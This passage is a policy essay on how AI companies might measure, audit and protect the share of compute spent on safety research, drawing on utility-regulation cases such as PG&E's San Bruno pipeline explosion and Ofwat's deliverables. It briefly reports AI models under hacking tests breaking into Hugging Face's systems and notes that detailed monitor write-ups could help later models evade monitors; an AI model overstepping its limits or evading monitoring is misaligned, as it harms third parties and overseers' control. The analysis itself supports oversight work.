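One week is also a short sample. Suppose safety research uses a steady 6 units of compute a week and all research uses 100. If a large training run then adds 40 units, safety's share falls to 4.3 percent, and if total research later drops to 70 units, the share rises to 8.6 percent. A single week can still give a rough idea of the share. The true share of research compute could have been 25 percent only if the uncounted safety work was more than three times as large as the counted work. That is possible if Anthropic did a lot of research that served both safety and other purposes, and the published figures don't rule it out.

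Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that for an outsider to check the estimate, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the workloads. Rerunning the classifier would catch errors in applying the definitions, but not definitions that are too generous or too strict. Anthropic says its outside evaluators will come from several organisations and will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

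### What other companies disclose

OpenAI has published figures on its total computing capacity and the cost of its safety monitoring, but these don't show what share of its compute goes to safety research. Outside estimates can fill in some missing totals and roughly check the totals companies claim. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for example, covers the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research and for running their models. Such estimates can't show how much compute a safety team gets, because chip deliveries and cloud contracts don't record what the chips will later run.

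Late in 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share such data. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit applies to the finished model, so nobody has to decide which chips were doing safety work, but it doesn't guarantee any compute for safety research.

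### Work that is hard to classify

A training run can make a model safer and more useful at the same time. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Kaplan says this same stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and to be honest and harmless. A log would show how many chips the run used, but not how much of that compute went toward making the model honest.

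Suppose a company uses 6 percent of its research compute purely for safety and another 20 percent for training of this mixed kind. It could report a safety share of 6 percent if it counted none of the mixed work, 16 percent if it counted half, or 26 percent if it counted all of it. Each method is defensible, so changing methods from one year to the next could make the safety share appear to have grown fourfold.

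Evaluations, the tests that companies run on their models, raise a similar problem. A safety team can use a test of whether a model can break into computer systems to judge how dangerous the model is, and the training team can use the same test to check whether its latest method worked. The purpose can also change after the test is over, when someone else reads the results.

Misuse filters and monitors are easier to recognise, but they are not research. Filters check customers' requests, while monitors track the AI agents that work inside the company. IT之家 reported that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Filters and monitors all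 use compute and probably prevent some harm, and they may also produce data that safety researchers can use.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather classify doubtful cases as capability research, even if some prove harmless, than let capability research pass as something else. They point out that the simplest watertight definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they make exceptions, including narrow safety work and narrow product development, so that companies can still use compute to improve safety and serve the public. If auditors found these two exceptions too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both.

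Their definition is meant for a cap on capability research, but its bias also suits a minimum for safety, because it keeps a company from meeting the minimum with work that mainly makes its models stronger. Anthropic's decision to leave out mixed projects has the same effect. The resulting count is still a poor estimate of how much safety work a company does, and it is too low for a company whose best safety methods also make its models more useful.

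Rules that count a model's total development compute face a related difficulty. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting in a way that is hard to game and doesn't discourage companies from managing risk, but these aims can conflict. If a law applies above a certain amount of compute, counting safety tests towards that threshold gives a company near it a reason to test less, while excluding them gives the company a reason to call more of its work safety testing.

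### OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after models it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI's 2023 promise was also for 20 percent, but of the company's compute. OpenAI has not said what share of its compute the covered work uses, so outsiders cannot calculate what share goes to the monitoring.

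A hypothetical example shows how much the way monitoring is counted could matter. A company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. It starts to monitor the riskiest half of its capability research. That half uses 25 units, so the monitors need another 5, and the company rents more chips to provide them.

| How the company reports it | Safety's share of all compute |
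|---|---|
| Before monitoring starts | 5 of 100 units, or 5% |
| After, counting safety research only | 5 of 105 units, or 4.8% |
| After, counting safety research and monitoring | 10 of 105 units, or 9.5% |

Safety's share has almost doubled under the broader count, although the safety researchers have no more compute than before. If the monitors covered all 50 units of capability research, that share would be 13.6 percent.

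The outcome is worse if the company can't rent more chips and takes the 5 units from safety research. It then has monitors but no safety research, and can still report that 5 percent of its compute goes to safety. A company could prevent monitoring from displacing research within the safety category by reporting the two separately, with a minimum for each.

Leaving monitoring out of the count entirely would also be a mistake. Monitors may well do more to prevent an accident this month than research whose results are two years away, and a company under pressure to raise its safety share shouldn't have to run fewer monitors to do so.

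### Safetywashing

Researchers worried about mislabelled safety work, usually called "safetywashing" by analogy with greenwashing, before any company published a compute share. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used the word for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They gave each of many language models a single capability score based on its results on ability tests, then checked how closely results on popular safety tests followed that score. Results on several safety tests followed it closely, including tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics. A company could therefore improve its results on these tests just by training a more capable model. Results on other tests, including some for bias, were much less closely related to general ability.

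Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should pursue goals that can be measured separately from general ability. For a compute budget, this would mean asking whether a project improves safety more than a general gain in ability would. That test is useful for reviewing finished projects, but a company has to label compute before it knows how an experiment will turn out. A correlation between safety and general ability across models also doesn't prove that a particular project is mislabelled, because a model that makes fewer false statements because it knows more is still safer in that respect. The correlation is better evidence against using a protected budget for the work, since the company would have wanted a more capable model anyway.

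The incentive to relabel work as safety has grown since 2024, when a generous label mostly improved a company's reputation. Under the caps and minimums proposed in 2026, the label would determine how many chips a project could have. Westover and Sheffield therefore want their definition to hold up even when companies reframe their work to avoid it.

### How a verified disclosure would work

Under a verified compute allocation disclosure, a company regularly reports how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean describe the procedure in the most detail.

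The company first logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. For research, the log also identifies the person responsible, the code and the data, along with any agent that started the job and any jobs that it started in turn. These links matter because AI agents now launch much of the work themselves. When a model serves customers, the log shows which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results were later used in training. It leaves out the conversation if the customer has arranged for the company not to keep a record.

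Next, the company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate affects safety's measured share of compute. If safety research uses 10,000 hours on old chips and the rest of the company uses 90,000 hours on new ones, safety's share is 3.6 percent when an old chip counts as a third of a new one and 5.3 percent when it counts as half. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies publish their rates so that readers can redo the calculation.

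AI models and people then sort the workloads by whether they advance capability. Those that advance capability and also improve safety count as capability work. The company estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, chips under repair and new racks not yet in service.

The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, lists discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimates the error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects from the work that the company says doesn't advance capability. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample. Larsen and Dean want the company to release the report through a channel with penalties for false statements.

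Twenty-six reports a year would show much more than Anthropic's single week, including whether safety's share falls before each launch and recovers afterwards. But a sudden rise in capability research might also reveal to rivals that a company has started a big training run. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audit, so a company could give the auditor fortnightly figures and the public a quarterly average.

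### One disclosure, several safety shares

Larsen and Dean illustrate the report with an invented company that is not slowing down.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent covers conversations that the company earns money from and then uses to improve its models. Counting it as capability work brings the capability total to 66 percent.

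No row is labelled "safety research". The closest is "other research", meaning research with little effect on capability. It could include product work unrelated to safety, and it excludes safety research that also makes models more capable. Even if all of it is safety research, the company can choose among several percentages.

| Base | Other research only | Other research and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
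| All compute (100) | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| All compute except idle chips (93) | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Research only (68), plus safeguards where counted (72) | 5.9% | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, even though the company uses its chips the same way in every case. The 5.9 percent figure is almost the same as Anthropic's estimate, which also leaves out filters and uses research compute as its base. Anyone comparing Anthropic with a company that reported 11 percent would need to know whether that company had included its filters.

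Publishing the whole table removes most of this freedom because readers can calculate whichever share they want. But it doesn't settle what belongs in each row, and small errors matter a great deal in the small rows. The share for idle chips is almost twice the share for "other research". If the company mistakenly counted 2 percentage points of safety research compute as idle, the true safety share would be 6 percent instead of 4.

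### How much an audit could miss

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total compute is easier to verify than its division between safety and other work. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, which gives auditors evidence that doesn't come from the AI company but doesn't show what the training is for.

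Lifland divides the auditor's job into two parts: checking that the compute in the records was used as the company claims, and checking that the company isn't using compute outside the records. The first part mostly requires judgement about research. The second is closer to an inventory, in which the auditor checks that chip deliveries, cloud bills and power use agree with the records.

A report could be wrong because executives lied or because staff hid something from them. Labels could also become less accurate without anyone lying, as teams learn which descriptions get their projects approved. Larsen and Dean still expect the requirement to improve a company's own checks, because a chief executive who has to vouch for a number will want to be sure it's right.

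The random sample gives some idea of what readers could catch. Suppose a fraction f of the compute in the "other research" row really belongs to capability research. The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one mislabelled project is

1 − (1 − f)^30

This comes to 79 percent if f is 5 percent, but only 26 percent if f is 1 percent. Over a year of fortnightly samples, a mislabelled project would almost certainly come up even if f were 1 percent. Recognising it from a short description written by the company is harder. If readers spot only one in ten of the mislabelled projects they see, the chance of catching one in a single report falls to 14 percent when f is 5 percent. An auditor who can read the code and question the researchers should do better.

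Auditors with that kind of access may not be able to share what they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. This arrangement is a good model for a compute audit. The percentage of compute spent on safety should be easier to publish than research findings, although the reasons for counting a particular project as safety work may not be.

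Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong motive to get around it. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under such a limit if they took extra measures.

If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the audit would work much better for checking a cap on capability research than for checking today's safety shares. A company that claimed to have cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent might be at 21, which is still a large cut, but one that claimed to use 4 percent for safety might be using none. The error would matter less for a minimum of 25 percent, since the true share would be at least 19. Misreporting on that scale is less likely while companies publish their figures voluntarily and nothing depends on them. For now, ordinary mistakes and generous definitions are probably the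 bigger problem.

### Publishing the research instead

Under an August 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues, a company would have to publish all the code and results from its protected safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that the company had published the work and would not need to judge whether it was really about safety.

The rule discourages cheating because a company that used safety compute to find a better training method would have to give the method to its rivals. Outsiders could also spot flagrant abuse by reading the results. If the work is real safety research, every other company can use it, and nobody has to repeat the experiments. The rule's main advantage over a disclosure based on labels is that it provides these benefits without a precise definition of safety.

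Auditors would still have to confirm that the published experiments used the chip-hours the company claims, since readers can't tell from a short paper whether the work took a thousand hours or a million. A company could also publish research that helps neither safety nor its rivals, such as larger versions of old experiments. The rule removes most of the reward for secretly doing capability research but gives companies no reason to do good safety research.

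Some safety research would be dangerous to publish. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were meant to measure hacking ability, and the full results of such tests could include working attack methods. Detailed accounts of how a monitor catches misbehaving agents would help people who want to evade it. They might also help later models evade it, since companies train models on public text. For the same reason, test questions lose much of their value once they are public.

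The rule could also change what safety teams study. The most useful experiments often involve a company's newest unreleased models, and publishing the code and results could reveal how the company built them. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that companies guard such details. A company that had to publish everything might shift its safety compute to older models because it has few secrets left to protect there, even though researchers would learn less about future dangers.

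Monitoring doesn't fit the rule either, because its results are records of what employees, agents and customers did. Publishing them would breach privacy and do little to show whether the compute had served its purpose. The rule is better suited to research, and monitoring and filters are better left to an auditor.

How well the rule works for research depends on the size of the exceptions. Suppose a company must use 25 percent of its compute for published safety research but may keep a fifth of that research private. It could then use 5 percent of its total compute for research that no outsider sees. The August proposal would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so a company that misused the exception to do capability research could double that amount.

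Delayed publication would reduce the need for permanent exceptions. A company could withhold a method of attack until developers had fixed the weakness, or a model's details until the model's release. An auditor could read work that has to stay private longer, then publish how much compute it used and a general reason for the secrecy. The auditor would still have to judge the purpose of that work, but in this example it would be a fifth of the safety research instead of all of it.

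## Utility accounts that return unspent safety money to customers

An audit may show that a company used less compute for safety than it promised, but by then the company has used the missing chip-hours for something else. Regulators of gas, electricity and water companies have the same problem with money. These companies are usually local monopolies, so a regulator decides in advance how much they may charge, based on a forecast of their costs, including safety work such as inspecting pipes. But once customers have paid, a company can often spend the money elsewhere, and it may keep what it saves by skipping an inspection.

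This makes utilities a close test of protected safety budgets. Unlike AI companies, utilities also have a regulator with legal power over their income, so a budget protection that fails for them is unlikely to work better in an AI company that supervises itself.

### Pacific Gas and Electric before San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a high-pressure gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In the *Presiding Officer's Decision* (Wetzell, 2014), a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, found that PG&E had committed 32 violations of safety law, many of which had continued for years.

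In 1985 the CPUC accepted PG&E's plan to replace 2,467 miles of old pipes and began approving money for the work. In 1992 consumer advocates objected that PG&E hadn't spent all the money approved earlier. The CPUC approved the full request anyway, adding only its "fervent hope" that PG&E would use the whole sum for replacing pipes. In 2000 PG&E moved the large transmission pipelines into a new risk management programme. By the end of 2010 it had replaced 25 miles of them, compared with the 165 miles it would have replaced at the old programme's pace of 15 miles a year.

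These figures come from the *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), in which the CPUC's safety staff argued the case against PG&E. The brief also reports an audit by Gary Harpster, the staff's expert witness, who calculated that from 1997 to 2010 PG&E's gas transmission and storage division spent $156.5 million less than the CPUC had approved. The shortfall was $116.6 million in capital spending, such as new pipe, and $39.9 million in operations and maintenance. The staff called all of it safety money, although the totals cover everything the division built, ran and repaired.

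PG&E's internal documents are clearer about safety. Its engineers preferred to inspect pipes with a "smart pig", an instrument that travels through the pipe. The cheaper method was to dig where corrosion seemed likely. PG&E used smart pigs for 54 percent of the miles it assessed between 2005 and 2008, but for only 13 percent in 2009 and 2010. A 2008 review noted that the engineers preferred smart pigs but that using them was "not financially viable at current funding rates". In 2010 PG&E planned to switch more inspections to the cheaper method, partly to make room in its 2011 and 2012 budgets for work it was postponing.

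PG&E's own expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, concluded that the division had overspent by $304 million. The two experts largely agreed on what PG&E had spent but disagreed about what the CPUC had approved. In most years the CPUC had accepted a settlement that set PG&E's rates without specifying how much was for construction or maintenance, so each expert had to infer the approved amounts. They disagreed most about capital spending from 2008 to 2010.

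| Basis for the approved amount | Approved | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpster: PG&E's forecasts to the regulator | $662 million | $610 million | $52 million under |
| PG&E's internal budgets | $616 million | $610 million | Slightly under |
| O'Loughlin: inferred from the total in the settlement | $335 million | $610 million | $275 million over |

The middle row is awkward for PG&E because the company's own budgets don't show the overspending its expert found. In 2004, the one year for which the CPUC had explicitly stated both amounts, the experts agreed that PG&E had underspent by about $70 million. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, the consultancy's summary of its work on the case, still says that spending equalled or exceeded the approved amounts and that the audit was deficient. The spending claim is hard to reconcile with the 2004 result if it applies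 to every year, but the total remains open to argument.

Nobody traced the unspent money to a particular use. Both experts agreed that the division had collected over $400 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit. Even if all the unspent money had become part of that surplus, most of the surplus would have come from other sources. O'Loughlin explained that PG&E set budgets across the whole company according to its priorities, regardless of which division had earned the money, and that other divisions had earned less than expected. He could not say where the surplus went or whether it became profit. The CPUC's staff pointed to dividends, bonuses, $2.3 billion of share repurchases and a reserve fund for the electricity business. PG&E spent money on these during the same years, but because its funds were pooled, none of that spending can be matched to money saved by skipping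 a particular inspection.

It is also uncertain whether fuller spending would have prevented the explosion. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section of pipe installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that failed to find it. A consultant for PG&E testified that budget limits between 2008 and 2010 had not affected planned inspections of the section that burst. The CPUC's staff objected that he cited no specific documents.

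Claims Journal (2013) reported that a second audit found a similar pattern in PG&E's smaller local gas lines, where about $50 million went unspent between 1999 and 2010. The auditor, Overland Consulting, couldn't say exactly how PG&E had used the money. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than customers had paid for.

### The one-way balancing account

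In 1992 California had only hoped that safety money would be spent as intended. In 2007 the CPUC told PG&E to spend all its money for replacing local pipelines on that work or explain at the next review why it hadn't. After San Bruno, state law went further. *CA Pub Util Code Section 969* (Public.Law) requires gas companies to keep a balancing account for the cost of inspecting, maintaining and repairing transmission pipelines. They must return any unspent money to customers, with interest, at the end of each rate cycle, the period of several years for which the CPUC sets rates.

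Suppose the CPUC approves $100 for pipeline inspections over one cycle. The company collects the $100 through customers' bills and records it in the account, along with the cost of the inspections it carries out. At the end of the cycle, the CPUC compares the two totals. If the company spent $70, the remaining $30 goes back to customers, usually through lower rates. If it spent $120 and the account is one-way, the company bears the extra $20.

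A two-way account also returns unspent money to customers, but it lets the company charge them for the extra 20 it spent. The regulator may first check that the costs were reasonable, as it does for the gas storage account described in PG&E's *Gas Preliminary Statement Part EJ* (2026).

| Arrangement | Company spends 70 of 100 | Company spends 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates | Keeps 30 | Bears 20 |
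| One-way account | Returns 30 | Bears 20 |
| Two-way account | Returns 30 | Collects up to 20 more from customers |

A 2011 California bill specified a one-way account. The current law guarantees the refund but lets the CPUC choose a two-way account instead.

The choice between a one-way and a two-way account matters when costs are hard to predict. Suppose a set of inspections will cost either 80 or 120, with equal probability. Under a one-way account with 100 approved, the company gains nothing if the work costs 80 and loses 20 if it costs 120, an average loss of 10. It therefore has reason to ask for 120 at the start, or to stop work when spending reaches 100. Under a two-way account, it breaks even in both cases. PG&E (2024) made this argument for a two-way account for a hydrogen demonstration project, whose design was unfinished and whose final cost was unknown.

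The drawback is that a company that expects to recover whatever it spends has little reason to control costs. Borden (2023) testified for TURN, a consumer group, about the accounts PG&E used for clearing trees near power lines. The CPUC had approved $252 million for routine tree work, and PG&E recorded $683 million. The danger of wildfires may have justified some of the increase, but Borden considered PG&E's extensive use of such accounts a cause of uncontrolled spending.

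For capital projects, the refund is smaller than the unspent amount. Customers pay for a new pipeline over many years, so a company that doesn't build it hasn't yet collected its full price. Under one PG&E tariff, customers therefore get back only the charges associated with the unspent capital. If customers pay $10 a year for every $100 of construction, a company that leaves $30 unspent owes them $3 for each year they paid.

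In every version, the refund removes a reason to skip safety work but adds no reason to do it. A company that spends 70 percent of its safety money and returns the rest is financially no worse off than one that spends it all, and it has 30 percent less work to manage. It may still prefer the refund if its engineers are busy elsewhere.

### California's spending reports

Balancing accounts cover only selected programmes, and California relies on reports for a wider range of safety work. PG&E has filed spending reports since 2011, according to the CPUC's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. In 2014 the CPUC ordered the utilities to compare, every year, their authorised and actual spending on reducing risk. The reports also count units of work, so a reader can see if a company spent its whole budget but finished only half the job.

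CPUC staff review each report. Their *2020 Pacific Gas & Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* concluded that PG&E had followed the CPUC's guidance on what to include. A report can follow that guidance even if it shows that the company left work undone. Cal Advocates, the state office that represents utility customers, was less satisfied with PG&E's report for 2023. It listed what it considered the ten largest problems with unaccounted-for funds and the amount of work completed, and attached its emails complaining about PG&E's answers to its questions.

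The dispute over what the CPUC had approved before San Bruno is not fully resolved either. According to the review by the CPUC (2025), PG&E's report for 2024 still compared its spending with "imputed adopted costs", which are inferred from CPUC decisions that don't state the amounts. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) recommends that the CPUC publish approved spending in a consistent table. Ava, a public agency that supplies electricity to customers in PG&E's territory, also says the CPUC doesn't regularly audit whether companies spend money as authorised. Customers may therefore pay for the same work more than once.

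A California Legislature analysis of a recent bill says the CPUC's audit branch is active and regularly audits utilities. The branch published an audit of PG&E's balancing accounts for 2024 (CPUC, 2026). The two claims are compatible if the auditors check selected accounts more often than they check how a whole approved budget was spent in the field.

### Spending and safety after San Bruno

After the explosion, the CPUC let PG&E collect $908 million for gas pipelines for 2015, almost $193 million more than in 2014, Utility Dive reported. The CPUC said it would enforce the spending through rate mechanisms, orders and reports. In 2017, PG&E reported spending $1.2 billion on gas transmission and storage, in line with approved funding but below its own budget of about $1.5 billion. That is better than the underspending in 2004, but the figure is PG&E's own and doesn't show what would have happened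 without the accounts.

The CPUC penalised PG&E $1.6 billion in 2015 and required $850 million of it to go to pipeline safety (*Decision Regarding $850 Million Penalty Allocation for Pacific Gas and Electric Company*). PG&E had to open a separate account for this money and provide detailed records of its use. But the CPUC applied the money to projects it had approved and removed their cost from what customers would pay. For those projects, the penalty replaced customers' money without adding to safety work, a form of displacement that customers probably welcomed.

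Evidence on safety is less encouraging. *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline* (Knickmeyer, 2015) quotes the CPUC's president, Michael Picker, who said that safety citations against PG&E were rising and that the company was big enough to shrug off financial penalties. The CPUC then proposed an investigation of PG&E's safety culture because incidents had continued. More citations may partly reflect closer inspection, and many of PG&E's problems had nothing to do with pipeline budgets. It is therefore unclear from this record whether balancing accounts made pipelines safer, but they plainly weren't enough to make PG&E a safe company.

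### Paying for finished work

A utility can spend the approved amount without doing the most useful work. In 2020 PG&E trimmed trees along about 1,800 miles of power lines but concentrated on the least risky lines, according to a CPUC document reported by Insurance Journal (2021). A balancing account would have recorded this as money spent for its approved purpose.

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, sets companies' funding every five years, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025). For 2025 to 2030, it introduced "price control deliverables", which specify what a company must deliver in return for some of its funding. Ofwat's *PR24 cost change process* (2026) says that companies must return funding for improvements they fail to deliver. In some cases Ofwat also rewards companies for finishing on time and penalises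 them for finishing late.

Suppose Ofwat allows a company £50 million to upgrade ten sewage works at £5 million each. If the company spent all £50 million but finished only eight, it would return nothing under a one-way account and £10 million under a deliverable. If it finished all ten for £45 million, it would have to return the £5 million saving under a one-way account. It would not have to under a deliverable alone, so it would still have a reason to work efficiently.

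Ofwat controls results separately, through performance commitments. Its *Common issues on outcomes* lists 24 commitments that apply to all companies and distinguishes them from the deliverables, which track completed work. Missing an earlier set of service targets cost the companies £114 million in lower bills, according to the Consumer Council for Water's *Customers set for rebate after water companies under-perform*.

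| What the regulator checks | Pipeline example | How safety can still suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $10 million spent on inspections | The company pays too much or inspects safe pipes |
| Work delivered | 100 miles inspected by a set date | The company chooses the 100 easiest miles |
| Results | Fewer leaks | Staff report fewer of the leaks they find |

The last of these risks is real. Until 2007, PG&E paid bonuses for reporting fewer leaks, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. Results are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, since a pipeline can deteriorate for decades without exploding.

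Economic Insight, a consultancy that advised the water company United Utilities, warned that deliverables can distort incentives and expose companies to unreasonable risks. A company that has promised a particular treatment plant may lose money by switching to a better solution. The consultancy was working for a company subject to the rules, but the objection is sound where the best method is still unknown. In *Our response to Ofwat's PR24 consultation on changes to Price Control Deliverables*, CCW, which represents customers, wanted independent checks at every stage and penalties strong enough to prevent delay.

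### Thames Water's late environmental schemes

Thames Water, which supplies London, shows why Ofwat wanted control over delivery. The company had committed to complete 812 environmental schemes between 2020 and 2025, but shortly before the deadline it told regulators that more than 100 would probably be late. Ofwat opened an investigation in February 2025 and said that customers had already paid for the work. A tracker by the law firm Peters & Peters, *Ofwat investigation into Thames Water admission over delays to water works* (2025), lists the case as ongoing.

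The schemes date from before price control deliverables, so their delay is weak evidence of how well deliverables work. But it shows that a company can be late with many promised projects before a regulator begins enforcement, and that the regulator may first learn the extent of the delays from the company.

Penalties may also be hard to collect. In May 2025 Ofwat imposed two on Thames Water in other cases, £104.5 million over its wastewater business and £18.2 million over dividends. Both were due that August, but Ofwat agreed to a payment plan under which the company would pay 20 percent of the total, about £24.5 million, by the end of September (Ofwat, 2025). A refund rule has a similar weakness if the company has already spent the customers' money on something else and has none left to return.

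### Ways around a refund rule

A manager with money left in a one-way account near the end of a cycle can return it or find something to spend it on. The manager gains nothing by returning it, and the regulator may then approve less next time. Spending it might do some good, but the manager will favour work that is quick to buy over work that reduces the most risk.

Relabelling other spending costs the company even less. If it has spent 70 on inspections, it can charge 30 of ordinary maintenance to the account and owe no refund. Its records will show 100 spent on inspections, though it has done no more inspecting. PG&E's pipe replacement shows a related risk, that a programme can keep its approved purpose while the work shrinks. According to Harpster, the risk management programme that took over pipe replacement in 2000 existed in name only after 2004.

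Delay is harder to prevent because it is sometimes sensible. A company may postpone an inspection to repair a newly discovered leak, as PG&E did with some corrosion work in 2009. A refund keeps the company from profiting from the postponement, and the regulator can approve the same work in the next cycle without charging customers twice, but the pipe stays uninspected in the meantime. PG&E's last rate settlement before its pipeline exploded ran from 2008 to 2010, so a refund at the end of that cycle would have reached customers more than three months after the explosion.

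All these rules also depend on records the company keeps. PG&E could not tell Harpster how many miles of its main gas lines it had checked for leaks, because each local office kept its own maps and logs. An inaccurate count of completed work would make an account, a spending report or a deliverable ineffective.

An outside observer can reduce this dependence. Filsinger Energy Partners (2025), a firm that reports to California's authorities on PG&E's wildfire work, attended hundreds of the company's meetings and reviewed its documents. An observer who hears managers decide to postpone a job doesn't have to wait for the annual report to learn about it. But observers mostly see what happens in meetings, and those who spend years with the same executives may become less willing to criticise them.

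### What a compute account would need

By inference from the utility cases, an AI company's compute account would need an approved amount, a ledger, and a recipient other than capability research for unused chip-hours.

The approved amount has to be an explicit number. If a company announced only a total research budget, a later dispute over how much of it was meant for safety would look like the one between Harpster and O'Loughlin. The company could state a number of chip-hours for each quarter, calculated from its promised share and adjusted for the quality of the chips. Settling the account every quarter, instead of over a rate cycle of several years, would also limit how long the company could postpone safety work.

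The workload log that Larsen and Dean propose could serve as most of the ledger. The ledger would also need to record the hours the safety team requested, the hours it received and the reason for any difference. Without a record of refused requests, hours that managers withheld would look the same as hours the team didn't want.

The hardest part for an AI company to copy is who receives the refund. A utility's customers paid for the safety work, so they are the obvious people to refund. An AI company's safety compute comes from its own pool, and if unused hours return to that pool, the managers who refuse the safety team's requests gain the chips, as they would without the account.

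Giving the safety team's unused chip-hours to paying customers wouldn't necessarily stop capability research from gaining compute. Suppose the team leaves 3 million chip-hours unused and the company uses them to serve customers. The company could then move 3 million of the hours it had planned for customers to capability research. The ledger would correctly show that customers received the unused hours, but capability research would have gained 3 million hours. Customers are a suitable recipient only if a cap also limits the compute used for capability research.

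Outside safety researchers would be a better choice, as long as the company didn't reduce the compute it already gave them. They would need approved projects ready to run, because chip-hours expire. They might also have to use publicly available models, since a company may not want outsiders experimenting on its unreleased ones. These limits make a transfer slower than letting another team use the idle chips, so it is worthwhile mainly when managers can influence how many hours the safety team leaves unused, for example by freezing its hiring. The company would transfer only the unused hours that the team may not carry over.

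A company could instead pay the value of the unused hours into an independent research fund. At an invented rental price of $3 an hour, 3 million hours would cost it $9 million. That would be cheap during a shortage, because the same hours could bring in over $60 million at Anthropic's rough average of seven dollars of revenue per dollar of compute spent on customers. A payment at the rental price would therefore let the company buy its way out of the promise in the quarters when the safety team most needed protection. To prevent this, the company would have to pay several times the rental price or hand over the chip-hours themselves.

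A safety budget doesn't need the other half of the one-way account, which makes utilities bear their own overspending to protect customers from high bills. If a safety team needs 120 chip-hours after the company approved 100, no customer needs protection from the extra 20, and a penalty would only turn the guaranteed minimum into a maximum.

Ofwat's approach would suit safety work that a company can specify in advance, such as testing a new model for hacking ability before release. The company would have to complete the test, however few chip-hours it took. The approach would suit exploratory research less well, because nobody can promise a discovery by a set date, and a team rewarded for completed projects would choose easy ones. Committing a protected amount of compute is more practical for that work.

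## Who may cut the budget: boards, regulators and headquarters

Someone has to set the approved amount in a compute account and agree to any reduction. If the executives who run products and capability research do both, the account will record their cuts but not prevent them. Internal auditors, British nuclear power stations and NASA have faced a similar problem.

### Taking a cut out of management's hands

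Most companies keep a list of decisions that managers can't make without the board's approval, such as buying another company or borrowing above a certain sum. An AI company could add any cut in the safety team's budget or compute to that list, or give the decision to a committee of directors who don't work for the company. The rule has to cover more than the team's percentage share, since managers can also reduce what the team gets by moving it to older chips or letting other jobs interrupt its work.

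The outcome also depends on what happens if no new budget passes. Suppose the committee wants safety to get 8 percent of compute and prefers shares closer to 8 over those further away. Management wants 2 percent and decides what to put to the vote. If safety gets nothing until a budget passes, the committee will accept 2 percent, because 2 is closer to 8 than zero is. If last year's share of 6 percent continues instead, the committee, with the same vote, will reject 2 percent and anything else below 6.

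The default should be last year's share of compute rather than last year's amount, because the company's total compute grows so quickly. But any default also preserves a share that was too small to begin with. In the example, management could block a rise to 8 percent by not proposing one, unless the committee can propose a budget itself.

The head of safety could write directly to the committee before any vote on a cut, explaining what work would stop and what risk that would leave. Management shouldn't edit the letter. The head of safety should have to write one even when agreeing with the cut, so that sending it doesn't look like defiance. Directors who have read a specific warning will also find it harder to claim later that they weren't told.

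The committee would also need the record of refused requests. An executive can leave a request unanswered until the experiment no longer matters, so the company might count a request as refused after ten working days without an answer. The totals will still need interpretation, because teams stop asking when they expect to be refused and ask for double when they expect to get half.

### The yearly total and the quarterly chips

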